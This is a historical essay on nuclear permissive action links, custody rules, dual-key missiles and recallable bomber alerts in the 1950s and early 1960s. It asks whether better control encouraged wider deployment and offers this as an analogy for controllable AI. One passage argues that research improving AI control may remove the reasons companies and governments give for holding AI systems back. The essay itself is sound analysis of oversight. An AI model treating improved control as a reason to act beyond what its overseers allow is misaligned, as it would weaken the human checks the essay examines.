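# Permissive action links and the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, and what they suggest about controllable AI

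## What the locks do and what is claimed for them

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that keeps the weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. The United States ordered the locks in 1962 for its nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, many of which it kept ready for delivery by allied aircraft and missiles. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, testimony to the US Senate, Feaver (2017), a political scientist who has studied nuclear command for three decades, counted the locks among the improvements that may have helped prevent disaster.

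A second claim is that governments, once they trusted the locks, deployed more nuclear weapons than they would otherwise have dared to, closer to danger and for longer. If so, the extra exposure offset part of the gain in safety.

### A bomb on a runway

In late 1960 members of the US Congress toured American nuclear storage sites in Western Europe with Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew recalled years later, in an account retold by Gizmodo, that at one airbase an American sentry was guarding West German fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to leave at a moment's notice. He said he had advised the sentry to shoot at the bombs if he ever feared that someone was about to misuse them.

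Officially, only the President of the United States could order the use of those bombs. As late as 1965 a newspaper report, *Open Secret*, cited unnamed sources who said that the President had always had full control of the warheads in allied weapons, including those on West German fighters. But the pilot had a working bomb, a fuelled aircraft and a runway. The safeguards against an unauthorized attack were the pilot's own discipline and one guard's willingness to shoot. Devices that keep a bomb from exploding in a crash would not have prevented one, because flying to a target and dropping the bomb in the ordinary way produces the motions those devices require before they let it explode.

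With a lock fitted, the pilot can still take off and drop the bomb over a city, but it will not produce a nuclear explosion without the code. An American chain of command holds the code and releases it only on proper authority. The aircraft is still on alert and the bomb is still in Germany, but having the bomb is no longer enough to use it. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes the effect as a separation between administrative control of nuclear forces and physical possession of the weapons.

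The lock does not take away the ally's power to refuse. Majnemer points out in *A Nuclear Veto?* that a host government can order its pilots to stand down even after Washington has authorised a strike, although the United States could then hold back the bombs and try to use its own aircraft.

A lock does not make unauthorised use impossible, because a thief with enough time and skill might get round it. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, notes that people in the field have always understood the locks as a way to delay use by whoever holds the weapon. A lock is also only as secure as the handling of its codes. Feaver ranks the reliability of the people involved first, then the rules on who holds the codes and who may pass them on, and the technology last.

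### The terms

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a US Department of Defense handbook, defines a permissive action link as a device that blocks arming or launching "until the insertion of a prescribed, discrete code or combination". The lock is one form of use control, which means measures that allow authorised use of a nuclear weapon and hinder any other use. Other forms include guards, coded launch orders and rules requiring two people to be present. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) describes measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and its glossary adds that "prevent" does not imply absolute assurance.

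Safety, as distinct from use control, concerns accidents such as fires, crashes, lightning strikes and dropped bombs. Engineers can set numerical targets for it. The Department of Defense handbook allows a chance of premature nuclear detonation of at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each serious accident. Such figures are much harder to give for unauthorised use, which depends on what people decide to do. Official usage does not separate the two so neatly, and the same handbook lists unauthorised actions among the things that safety measures guard against. But the distinction matters for the aircraft on the runway, because a lock that protects against the pilot does little about a fuel fire under the aircraft.

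Custody means responsibility for guarding a weapon, moving it and deciding who may come near it. US law reserved custody of American warheads to Americans even when an ally owned the aircraft or missile that would carry them, which is why the sentry at the German base was American. Under nuclear sharing, the NATO arrangement built on that rule, allied forces train to deliver US nuclear weapons kept on their territory, but the weapons stay in American custody until Washington releases them. By the estimate Majnemer uses, about 100 American bombs, all with locks, remain in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Some are for American aircraft to deliver.

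Dispersal was the official word for moving nuclear weapons out of central storage to units and bases, including allied ones. In the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), for example, officials told senior members of Congress that the president had decided to resume "dispersal" to "non-US NATO forces". Quick reaction alert was the practice of keeping a few aircraft loaded and able to take off within minutes. American fighter units called this practice "Victor Alert", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Victor Alert* takes its title from that name.

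### Always and never

Every government with nuclear weapons wants them to work whenever it gives the order and at no other time. Feaver calls the conflict between these two demands the always/never dilemma. Deterrence requires that the weapons always work when ordered, because an enemy who thinks a well-designed first strike would disable them has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. They must never detonate without an order because the harm could be so great. Even one such detonation might set off a wider war.

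Steps that help with "always" tend to hurt "never", and the reverse. If leaders let lower commanders fire without waiting for the capital, a surprise attack on the capital achieves less, but more people can start a nuclear war. If leaders require several layers of approval, Arceneaux notes, the response slows and the arsenal becomes more vulnerable to an attack on its leaders. Keeping a loaded aircraft on the runway helps with "always", while locking its weapons helps with "never" but adds a step, because a code must now reach the base, perhaps after the enemy has cut communications.

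Soldiers and civilian leaders both accept the two demands, but they are responsible for preventing different failures. A commander near the border has to think about a unit that is about to lose its position and holds a weapon it cannot fire, while a president has to think about an explosion that no one in Washington ordered, possibly set off by an ally. Arceneaux finds that the tightest forms of central control also typically reflect political leaders' distrust of their own armed forces. When control is so tight that the rules stop subordinates doing their jobs, they invent ways round them, and their superiors may not know. Feaver describes this as a "paradox of control".

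When officials first proposed the locks, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. If a lock reduces readiness as much as it improves control, a government that fits locks has no new reason to disperse its weapons. The argument that locks encourage deployment assumes that a lock greatly reduces the chance of unauthorised use while reducing readiness only slightly. A government can then disperse its weapons more widely and keep them on higher alert with no more risk of unauthorised use than before.

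### Two meanings of "positive control"

Writers use the phrase "positive control" in two nearly opposite senses. In the US Air Force, it referred to positive control launch, a procedure in which bomber crews sent off on warning of an attack turned back unless they received a coded order to continue.

In academic writing, positive control is the assurance that weapons will work when leaders want them to, and negative control is the set of barriers against their use at other times. Narang applies the label "fail deadly" to a force that favours positive control, so that the people who hold the weapons can still fire them if they stop hearing from the central authority. A bomber crew that hears nothing goes home under the Air Force's meaning of positive control, but may be able to attack under the academic one. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) follows the academic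 usage. Majnemer uses "positive control" slightly differently, to mean the power to authorise use, and official American documents also apply the term loosely to any weapon under proper authority.

From here on, "positive control" means only the bomber procedure. The assurance that weapons will work on command counts as part of the "always" half of the dilemma.

### The enabling claim

The enabling claim is that better control over a dangerous capability leads its owner to deploy more of it, closer to danger or for longer. It is a case of what students of road safety and insurance call risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk once a safeguard makes each act safer. The claim has three versions, and a little arithmetic shows how they differ. For small risks, the expected number of unauthorised detonations is roughly

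N × p × T

where N is the number of weapons deployed, p is the chance per weapon per year that someone sets it off without authority, and T is the number of years the weapons stay. A lock lowers p. According to the "more weapons" version, governments respond by raising N. In the "riskier places or higher readiness" version they move weapons nearer to a border, hand them to less reliable units or keep them loaded on aircraft, all of which pushes p part of the way back up. The "longer stays" version concerns T: weapons that might have gone home remain, because nobody is alarmed enough to remove them.

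Suppose, with invented numbers, that locks cut p to a tenth of its former value and that the government then doubles its deployment and keeps it in place three times as long. The risk of unauthorised use still falls to six tenths of what it was. So the enabling claim can be true even if the locks reduce the overall risk of unauthorised use. But the locks leave the accident rate per weapon about the same, so the expected number of accidents rises about sixfold. The extra deployment may also make a deliberate nuclear war more or less likely, which the locks don't directly affect.

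Narang makes an argument close to the readiness version, though it covers procedures and personnel as well as locks. Most nuclear states do not give their forces the physical ability to fire in peacetime. Those that do are either so confident in their barriers against misuse that they see little danger, or so afraid of losing contact with their forces that they accept the danger. Narang places the Cold War United States in the confident group, with Britain's missile submarines and probably France. In Narang's account, that group's characteristic failing is complacency, and its risk of misuse accumulates over the years.

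### Causing and permitting

Even where deployments grew after the locks arrived, the locks may have either caused the growth or only permitted it. A lock causes a deployment when it creates the wish for it, for example if an air force asks for bombs at exposed forward bases only because locks now make it sensible to keep them there. It permits a deployment when generals or allies already want it, but someone with the power to stop it objects that control is too weak, and the lock resolves that objection. In both cases the shipment would not have gone without the lock, but in the second the lock does not explain why anyone wanted it.

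The objection might also have given way without the lock, under pressure from allies or from a crisis. In that case, the lock makes the deployed weapons safer but does not increase their number. This is hard to distinguish from a case in which the lock permitted the deployment, because in both an objection is followed by a lock and then a shipment. Events in 1962 roughly fit that sequence. President Kennedy had halted new shipments to allied forces after Congress objected to how allies held the weapons, and that year he both decided to resume shipments and ordered the locks.

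People who study AI cite the case because they see the same pattern in their own field. Some companies and governments hold back AI systems, or limit what they may do, on the grounds that nobody can yet control them well enough. Research that improves control may remove that reason for restraint. Safety researchers should expect different results from success depending on whether better control would cause wider use or only permit it.

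### What would count as evidence

The "more weapons" version can be tested by comparing weapon counts by year, country and type with the dates on which each type received locks. Growth concentrated in locked types would support it, especially if officials cited the locks when they approved the shipments. Equal growth among types without locks would undermine it, as would delivery schedules drawn up before anyone proposed a lock. An association between locks and forward deployment proves little by itself. Feaver observes that in the later Cold War the locks were on weapons in remote settings close to potential battlefields. We would see this pattern whether locks led officials to deploy weapons farther forward or engineers put locks on the weapons that were already most exposed.

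The aircraft on the runway count against the version of the claim about places and readiness, because they were loaded and on alert in 1960, before any order to fit coded locks. Narang notes that American battlefield weapons in Europe had few barriers against use until the 1960s, and that the United States gave its forces the ability to use them because it judged the Soviet threat severe enough to require it. Arceneaux finds that states that keep their forces ready to fire in peacetime typically do without such locks, while states with extensive locks tend to hand over the ability to fire only late in a crisis. Arceneaux's pattern is weaker evidence against the enabling claim than it looks, because that claim concerns where the weapons are, and a locked bomb can sit at the front without anyone there being able to fire it. The claim would be better supported by a particular base or alert practice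 that commanders had requested, been denied because of concerns about control, and been granted once the locks were in.

The claim that the locks led to longer stays is the hardest to test, because the evidence would be withdrawals that did not happen. The strongest evidence would be a proposal to bring weapons home that officials rejected because the locks had made withdrawal unnecessary. Majnemer reports that supporters of today's deployments give different reasons for them, namely that the bombs offer a limited nuclear option against Russia and represent the American commitment to the alliance. Those are reasons to want the weapons in Europe with or without locks, so if the locks affect the length of the stay, they do so by permitting it rather than by motivating it.

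## 1954 to 1960: Nuclear weapons reach Europe with guards but no coded locks

The United States stationed its first complete nuclear bombs in NATO Europe in September 1954, in Britain. Bomb casings had been there since the summer of 1950, when President Truman approved the shipment of 89 sets without their nuclear cores. In bombs of that generation, the plutonium or uranium was in a removable capsule that the crew would insert into the casing after take-off. The capsules stayed in the United States with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so nobody at a foreign base had a usable weapon.

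President Eisenhower gave up that safeguard in stages. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret study, records that in June 1953 he approved sending capsules abroad, at first only to ships and bases where the United States could decide alone. By mid-1954 the military had authority to keep complete weapons in Britain and West Germany. Later in the decade, designers began sealing the core inside the bomb, so the two could no longer be stored apart.

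### What arrived, and how many

US nuclear bombs reached West Germany in March 1955. Over the next three months, US forces there also received nuclear shells for a 280 mm gun and warheads for the Matador cruise missile, the Honest John rocket and the Corporal missile. *United States Nuclear Weapons Deployments Abroad, 1950-1977* (Norris, 1999) lists the arrivals in order and gives the size of the entire US stockpile at the end of each fiscal year.

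| Year | Weapons new to NATO Europe | Countries receiving their first weapons | US stockpile worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Aircraft bombs | Britain | 1,703 |
| 1955 | 280 mm shells, Matador, Honest John, Corporal | West Germany | 2,422 |
| 1956 | 8-inch artillery shells | | 3,692 |
| 1957 | Demolition charges | Italy | 5,543 |
| 1958 | Redstone, Thor | France (casings only) | 7,345 |
| 1959 | Nike Hercules, Mace | Turkey | 12,298 |
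| 1960 | Lacrosse, Jupiter | Netherlands, Greece | 18,638 |

The date for Italy may be too late. An appendix to the Department of Defense history lists Honest John and Corporal warheads in one country from August 1956. Censors removed the country's name, but its other entries fit Italy.

The Honest John rocket flew about 38 kilometres, so its crew had to be close to the fighting. The Thor missiles based in England had a range of 3,200 kilometres. Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile, was useful only if its crew could fire within minutes of a warning.

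Nobody outside the government has exact yearly totals for Europe. The history includes a graph of them, but censors blacked out the numbers on the vertical axis. *7,00 Warheads in NATO's Forces*, a 2015 post on the declassified-records blog Unredacted, reports that the Department of Energy refused a request for the figures without explanation. In a 1999 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Norris, Arkin and Burr worked out the missing scale from other evidence and estimated that the total rose to almost 3,000 weapons by 1960, including those for both American and allied forces. That was a little under a sixth of the American stockpile. Norris estimated a combined 408 weapons for Greece, Italy and Turkey in 1961, the year before Kennedy ordered the locks.

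### Why the weapons went forward

The United States deployed nuclear weapons in Europe mainly because the Soviet army was so strong. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen, 2005) gives the original purpose of the deployment as countering a Soviet invasion. NATO's members had not raised the conventional forces they had set as their goal. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration adopted a strategy of responding with nuclear weapons to all but the most minor aggression, partly to save money and manpower. Late in 1954 it decided to make nuclear weapons available to NATO forces to make up for the missing troops. NATO then adopted a strategic concept, MC 14/2, under which its supreme commander was to defend as far forward as possible and count on using tactical nuclear weapons from the start.

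The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that nuclear weapons had to be in Europe before a war began, because broken communications, transport problems and enemy attack would hinder any attempt to move them there afterwards. In 1955 they added that commanders planned to use a major portion of their weapons in the first few days. They also thought that spreading the stockpile over many sites would make it less vulnerable, and that storing weapons in Europe would reassure the allied public.

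American officials also hoped that allies with access to American weapons would have less reason to build their own. But when Congress considered wider nuclear cooperation in 1958, some scientists and pacifist groups warned that it might help a fourth country join the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as a nuclear power. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

In December 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites, NATO's heads of government met in Paris and agreed to establish stocks of nuclear warheads in Europe. In July, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said the United States was studying whether to give NATO custody of the stockpile. Under the December plan, the United States would instead keep custody of the warheads until war, when it would release them to the NATO commander for use by nuclear-capable forces, including allied ones.

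Host governments put up little resistance. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* reports that the West German and Italian governments did not object to storage or ask when or how the United States might use the weapons. Denmark officially barred nuclear weapons from its territory, including Greenland. But Norris and colleagues found that when the US government asked whether Denmark wanted advance notice of any deployment there, the Danish government gave a noncommittal answer. The US Air Force kept four bombs in Greenland for part of 1958.

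### Custody at an allied base

At an allied missile unit, the host country operated the missiles and launchers. It also provided the storage site, housed the American detachment and protected the site against saboteurs and enemy troops. The Americans maintained the warheads and controlled access to them. Under the official standard, an unauthorised person should have to commit "an act of force" to get a weapon or secret information about it.

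For slower weapons such as Honest John and Corporal, the Department of Defense history sets out the procedure:

1. In normal peacetime conditions the warheads stayed in storage, apart from the missiles.
2. In an advanced state of alert, crews could mount the warheads on the missiles, but only if the responsible American commander specifically authorised it.
3. The American custodian kept back a part without which the warhead could not detonate. This was the nuclear capsule or, on a sealed weapon, an arming plug.
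4. When an order to use the weapon arrived, the custodian checked that it was genuine and then inserted the missing part.

The arming plug offered some of the protection of a coded lock, because an ally who seized the missile would still need the plug to arm the warhead. But unlike a code held at a distant headquarters, the plug was kept by an American nearby, and anyone strong enough to take the warhead might take the plug too.

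Nike Hercules needed a different procedure because some of its missiles had to stand on their launchers with warheads fitted. For these missiles, the Americans held the arming plugs and the rocket motor igniters and controlled the firing console.

### Two keys for Thor and Jupiter

The United States supplied intermediate-range ballistic missiles to its allies, sending Thor missiles to Britain and Jupiter missiles to Italy and later Turkey. The warheads stayed on the missiles. Defense officials said that removing a vital part would delay a launch too much and might make the system less safe.

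Control therefore depended on a dual-key arrangement. An allied officer held one key and an American officer held another, and a nuclear launch required both. Either government could stop the launch by telling its officer not to turn the key. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a study of NATO decision-making, describes an additional political safeguard for Britain, an understanding that the president and prime minister would decide jointly before American nuclear weapons were used from British bases. Washington would not give all NATO members a similar veto because it feared that one of them could block a response to a Soviet attack.

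The keys helped stop one officer from acting alone, but they were less effective against an allied government willing to use force, because the American key was at the launch site with the missile. The Defense Department still held that the American officer's power to prevent a launch gave the United States full possession of the warhead.

### Quick reaction alert

Fighter-bombers were the hardest case because a squadron that stored its bombs in a bunker kept weapons and aircraft apart but needed time to load the bombs, and a surprise attack might destroy the aircraft first. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander, an American general who also led US forces in Europe, decided to place allied strike units on quick reaction alert, and the order took effect that July.

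The commander authorised allies he considered capable to keep two aircraft per squadron loaded and ready to leave within fifteen minutes. The rest of the squadron's bombs stayed in storage, although he could order more aircraft loaded during periods of tension. American custodians had to keep control of the loaded bombs until he released the bombs for use, and the aircraft could not fly with them before then.

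But the bombs were no longer physically separate from the aircraft. The allied aircraft carried complete weapons, so the custodian had no capsule or plug to withhold. Norris and colleagues call the early arrangements "amazingly lax" and write that West German pilots on alert had virtual control of the bombs. That left only the guards, such as the sentry Harold Agnew met at a German airbase in late 1960.

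### What the law required

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the president to transfer nuclear weapons to the Department of Defense but did not allow a foreign government to possess one. Congress amended the act in 1958 to let allies receive more information and some non-nuclear parts of weapons. During the hearings, defense officials assured Congress that nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft or missiles meant to carry them.

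Loaded aircraft on alert plainly broke that assurance. Whether they also broke the law depended on what counted as possessing a weapon. The Defense and State Departments argued that an American guard and a ban on take-off were enough to keep the weapons in American possession. Representative Chet Holifield, acting chairman of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, partly agreed at a hearing in February 1960. He thought a guard beside a loaded aircraft was almost as good as a guard outside a storage bunker, but that American custody ended once the aircraft took off. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought an American bomb on an allied aircraft was already in joint custody, which the law did not permit.

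James Ramey, who ran the committee's staff, made a similar argument about missiles in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. He wrote in 1960 that the two-key system gave the United States joint possession at most, and complained that no one had officially told the committee about the system until it asked.

Relying on a lone sentry was hard to reconcile with the law because he might have had only seconds to decide whether a take-off was authorised. His presence nominally met the "act of force" standard, but the arrangement was very different from what Congress had heard in 1958. The committee's inspection later in 1960 turned the dispute into a demand for change.

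### Deployment before the locks

By the end of 1960 the United States had complete nuclear weapons in six European NATO countries, and none of those weapons had a coded lock. Allied aircraft were already on quick reaction alert. Large deployments, forward bases and high readiness therefore did not require locks.

Worries about control slowed the early shipments. In 1952 Truman was willing to send bomb casings only to stable countries with enough American troops to protect the weapons. He told the Pentagon that he did not yet feel justified in "widening the area of risk". The Joint Chiefs replied that storing complete weapons abroad was no riskier than keeping American troops and other equipment there. In 1954 Eisenhower approved dispersal overseas as far as military readiness required. In this case a military argument and a change of president overcame the objection without any new control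 device.

Some existing controls weakened as the weapons spread. In 1955 Eisenhower left bombs with yields above 600 kilotons in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission, even at military bases, and the commission sent civilians to watch over them. The Joint Chiefs complained that this hurt readiness. Military officers soon replaced the civilians while formally acting for the commission, and in 1959 Eisenhower transferred custody of all dispersed weapons to the Defense Department. Ramey called such arrangements "fictions" and asked whether the same thing was now happening between the United States and its allies.

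A broad version of the enabling claim, in which American guards and legal rules count as better control, is consistent with the deployments of the 1950s. The 1957 stockpile plan would have been illegal without American custodians, and the Joint Chiefs' own rules allowed weapons to go only to sites with adequate storage. But officials relaxed those controls when they interfered with readiness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that confidence in control determined how quickly weapons were deployed.

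Years before Kennedy ordered the locks, the military also wanted far more nuclear weapons than it had. In 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin told Congress that the Army needed a total of 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 20,000 to support allies. In June 1958, the Joint Chiefs recommended a national stockpile of between 51,000 and 73,000 warheads by 1968.

The number of nuclear weapons deployed in Europe grew from zero in mid-1954 to almost 3,000 in 1960, or roughly 500 a year. If it kept growing at about that rate after the locks arrived, the growth alone would not be evidence that the locks caused it.

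## 1957 to 1968: Recallable bombers and the airborne alert

While allied squadrons in Europe were loading American bombs, the US Air Force was looking for a way to protect the long-range bombers of its Strategic Air Command (SAC) from a surprise attack. SAC expected to carry out most of any nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The Air Force adopted positive control launch, the turn-back rule for bombers sent off on warning. This control was a procedure, not a lock, and the number of armed bombers on alert rose steeply afterward.

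### How the bombers turned back

According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the sequence began when American radar picked up unidentified objects. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, or a deputy chose an emergency war plan at the underground command post near Omaha and sent the order to some or all of about 70 bases. The alert crews took off towards their targets by way of a turning point that varied by mission.

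Crews took off with instructions to return home from that point unless they had received the "go" word. They would therefore turn back if their radio broke or headquarters was destroyed before the word reached them. Crew members had to act together to authenticate an attack order, at least in an Air Force film published by Burr (2010), a historian of nuclear policy.

The rule depended on crews obeying it. Burr quotes Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot, who wrote that the aircraft had no electronic interlock to stop a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. The procedure protected well against a misunderstanding or a lost message, but much less against a crew that had decided to attack.

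Requiring a "go" order also reduced readiness. By March 1958, the Air Force had got the order to 95 percent of the aircraft in its tests. In a war, the other 5 percent would have turned back with their bombs. That April, Eisenhower asked whether crews could wait near the turning point instead of going straight home, which would have given him more time to decide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that the war plans already used nearly all of the bombers' range, so only a few had enough fuel to circle.

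### Launching on a doubtful warning

Without a way to turn the bombers back, leaders facing an uncertain warning could only keep them on the ground and perhaps lose them, or send them to attack and perhaps start a war over a radar fault. Positive control let leaders launch the bombers on a warning and decide later whether to attack.

The Air Force chief of staff made this argument to the Joint Chiefs in March 1958, in the *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, which the State Department later published. He expected the coming missile-warning radars to produce false alarms. He wrote that the United States would not want to fire missiles on such a warning, because it could not turn them back, but that it could launch bombers "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". He had already acted on this reasoning on 1 March, when he instructed Power to launch the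 alert force automatically in a defence emergency. Because bombers could be recalled, the Air Force could delegate the decision to launch them while higher authority kept the decision to attack.

Civilian planners drew the same contrast. In July 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for defence policy, listed recall as an important advantage of bombers. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) reports that the board doubted the United States would fire "irrecallable" missiles on a system's warning alone. By one witness's account, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told a general that the country would never launch on warning alone while he and Kennedy were in office.

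This is unusually good evidence for the enabling claim, because the same government, facing the same threat, was willing to launch recallable bombers but reluctant to launch missiles. The reluctance did not last, and by 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch missiles on warning, even though they still could not be recalled.

### The Soviet complaint

Newspapers had known of the turn-back rule since November 1957. In April 1958 further press releases, apparently approved by the Defense Department, drew a formal protest from the Soviet Union, which on 18 April asked the United Nations Security Council to stop American aircraft with atomic and hydrogen bombs from flying towards Soviet borders. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* shows that the publicity distressed Eisenhower. He still approved most of the speech that Henry Cabot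 Lodge, the American ambassador, was to give in reply.

Lodge answered that the procedure was safe because no bomber would go on to attack without a further order. American diplomats also tried to change the subject. *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter* included draft resolutions proposing an inspection zone in the far north to guard against surprise attack. United Nations records show that on 2 May the Soviet Union vetoed the American resolution, casting the only vote against it, while ten members voted for it. The Soviet resolution received one vote for, nine against and one abstention.

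The American reply addressed the danger that a crew would attack by mistake, but not how Soviet commanders might react to approaching bombers when they could not know that the crews meant to turn back. The NSC discussed that question in late May. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles said that the Joint Chiefs expected no Soviet reaction, because the Soviets would not recognise the launch for what it was. The flights would stay clear of Soviet early-warning radar, and he expected the Soviets to take the same care with their bombers. Quarles conceded that there was "a certain risk". Eisenhower agreed with the conclusions, and the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, saw no need for a formal estimate of how Moscow would respond.

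Canadian officials were increasingly worried that armed American overflights might trigger a war, according to 1959 State Department memos described in the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs*.

### From the runway into the air

Strategic Air Command (SAC) began its ground alert on 1 October 1957, with loaded aircraft and crews close by. According to an internal account from SAC headquarters, the first force had 129 bombers with 138 weapons. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, told the press that November that his crews could take off within 15 minutes, but in the internal account, the last aircraft at American bases would be airborne within two hours.

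The share of SAC's bombers and refuelling tankers on alert grew from 11 percent in 1957 to a third in 1960. Kennedy then raised the goal to half. *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), SAC's official history of the alert, gives the numbers of aircraft and missiles at the end of each year.

| End of year | Bombers on ground alert | B-52s on airborne alert | Intercontinental missiles on alert |
|---|---|---|---|
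| 1958 | 233 | 0 | 0 |
| 1959 | 327 | 11 | 0 |
| 1961 | 519 | 10 | 26 |
| 1962 | 625 | 12 | 143 |
| 1964 | 464 | 9 | 864 |
| 1965 | 314 | 12 | 829 |
| 1966 | 301 | 3 | 887 |
| 1967 | 223 | 4 | 955 |
| 1968 | 166 | 0 | 978 |

Power also wanted bombers in the air at all times, so that missiles could not destroy them on the runway. In July 1958 military briefers asked Eisenhower to approve a trial. Their script, *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958), proposed about 1,000 flights over the following year, including practice launches of the ground alert. Together, the flights would carry weapons 1,750 times, often reusing the same ones. In the first phase, a B-52 with two bombs would leave Loring Air Force Base in Maine every six hours, so that three were always within reach of Soviet targets.

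That trial, called Head Start, ran from 15 September to 15 December 1958 on a route over Canada and Greenland. The Canadian government allowed four overflights a day. American officials did not ask Denmark for permission because they believed that existing agreements already let them operate freely over Greenland. A second trial in 1959 kept five B-52s airborne for four months, and by early 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert missions. Even after SAC announced the flights that January, it had to call them "airborne indoctrination training".

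The airborne alert flights of the 1960s are best known as Chrome Dome. Air Force Magazine (2011) describes two main routes, one across the Atlantic with refuelling over the Mediterranean, and the other around Canada with refuelling near Alaska. Up to 12 armed bombers were in the air at once. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, SAC expanded the flights and armed all its bombers, and had no flying accidents on the airborne alert.

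Power wanted far more than twelve planes in the air. Time's *SAC'S Deadly Daily Dozen* reported that he hoped to keep at least a quarter of his planes up, which would cost an extra $750 million a year, but had obtained only $185 million. So after officials had accepted the control arrangements, money limited the airborne alert.

### Recall was one reason among several

Officials said they could launch bombers on a doubtful warning because they could recall them. They relied less on recall for the rest of the alert.

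SAC had been planning the ground alert since 1956 and began it in October 1957, before the Air Force reported its tests of the "go" word to the Joint Chiefs. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, an official study (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), traces the 15-minute ground alert, the turn-back rule and the airborne alert to the same fear that Soviet missiles would leave almost no time to react. Loaded bombers on a runway also did not need a recall procedure until someone ordered them to take off. Recall made the alert force more useful, because SAC could launch it early, but the force would probably have existed without it.

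When presenting the airborne alert, the briefers assured Eisenhower that the bombers would always be under positive control, but they spent much more time on the bombs. They said the Air Force had never flown fully assembled nuclear weapons before because the older designs were too hazardous. The new sealed-pit weapons, which had the nuclear core built in, would not produce a nuclear explosion if fire or impact set off their conventional explosive at one point. The briefers put the chance of a nuclear detonation in a crash at "essentially zero".

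So a safeguard did help make the airborne alert acceptable, but it was a safety measure against accidents as well as a procedure against unauthorised attack.

Neither safeguard dealt with radioactive contamination, which a crash could cause without a nuclear explosion. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the first trial confined to Loring so that a crash on take-off or landing could contaminate only one base. A B-52 had caught fire there in June 1958, and another crashed nearby in early September. Eisenhower did not let the Head Start bombers carry nuclear weapons until mid-October, a month into the trial, and Burr suggests safety concerns may have been the reason.

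### Palomares and Thule

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 on a Chrome Dome flight collided with its tanker while refuelling off the coast of Spain. Seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft died. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs, and the conventional explosive in two of them went off when they hit the ground near the village of Palomares, scattering radioactive material. Cleanup crews shipped 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the Navy recovered it after a long search.

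SAC's history describes the alert as free of incidents until that day. That overlooks January 1961, when a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs.

In January 1968 another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland while attempting an emergency landing. It burned and left radioactive debris on Danish territory, although Denmark had banned nuclear weapons.

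None of the sealed-pit bombs produced a nuclear explosion, as the briefers had promised in 1958. Recall had no bearing on either crash, since both crews were following orders and a coded message could not have prevented a mid-air collision or put out a fire. Every hour in the air with live weapons carried some risk of a crash, however reliably the crews would have turned back from an attack.

Crashes could also increase the risk of war. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan explained that the Thule bomber's mission was to watch over the base's missile-warning radar. If SAC lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a breakdown. A detonation of one of the plane's bombs near the base could have caused the kind of false alarm the patrol was meant to guard against, because SAC might have lost contact with the radar and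 the bomber at the same time, just as it would have in a Soviet attack.

Strategic Air Command (SAC) cut the number of bombers in the air after Palomares, from 12 at the end of 1965 to three a year later, and stopped the armed flights shortly after Thule. SAC's historians write that the two accidents contributed to the decision but were not enough to cause it by themselves. The flights had become too expensive, and missiles in hardened silos could now survive an attack and respond within minutes. By April 1964 SAC had as many intercontinental missiles on alert as bombers on the ground. The missiles were cheaper to keep ready, but nobody could call them back after launch.

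## 1960 to 1962: Congress objects, Kennedy halts shipments and orders locks

The turn-back rule applied only to American bomber crews. Allied aircraft and missiles in Europe also carried American weapons, which a foreign crew or government could use without American consent. In November and December 1960, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the allied forces, and its members afterward asked for coded locks.

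### The inspection of NATO bases

Representative Chet Holifield led the group, which visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries from Britain to Turkey. A senator, three other representatives and a member of the Atomic Energy Commission travelled with him. The committee had also asked two consultants, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and John Foster of the Livermore weapons laboratory, to look into electronic locks.

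Holifield described the group's concerns to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said American custody at the bases had been a mere token, and he saw a needless risk of espionage and sabotage where the host government was unstable or Communists had infiltrated it. Agnew had suggested an electronic device, with a master control in American hands, to protect against theft of the weapons or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". After the trip, the members took the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories began work and promised quick results.

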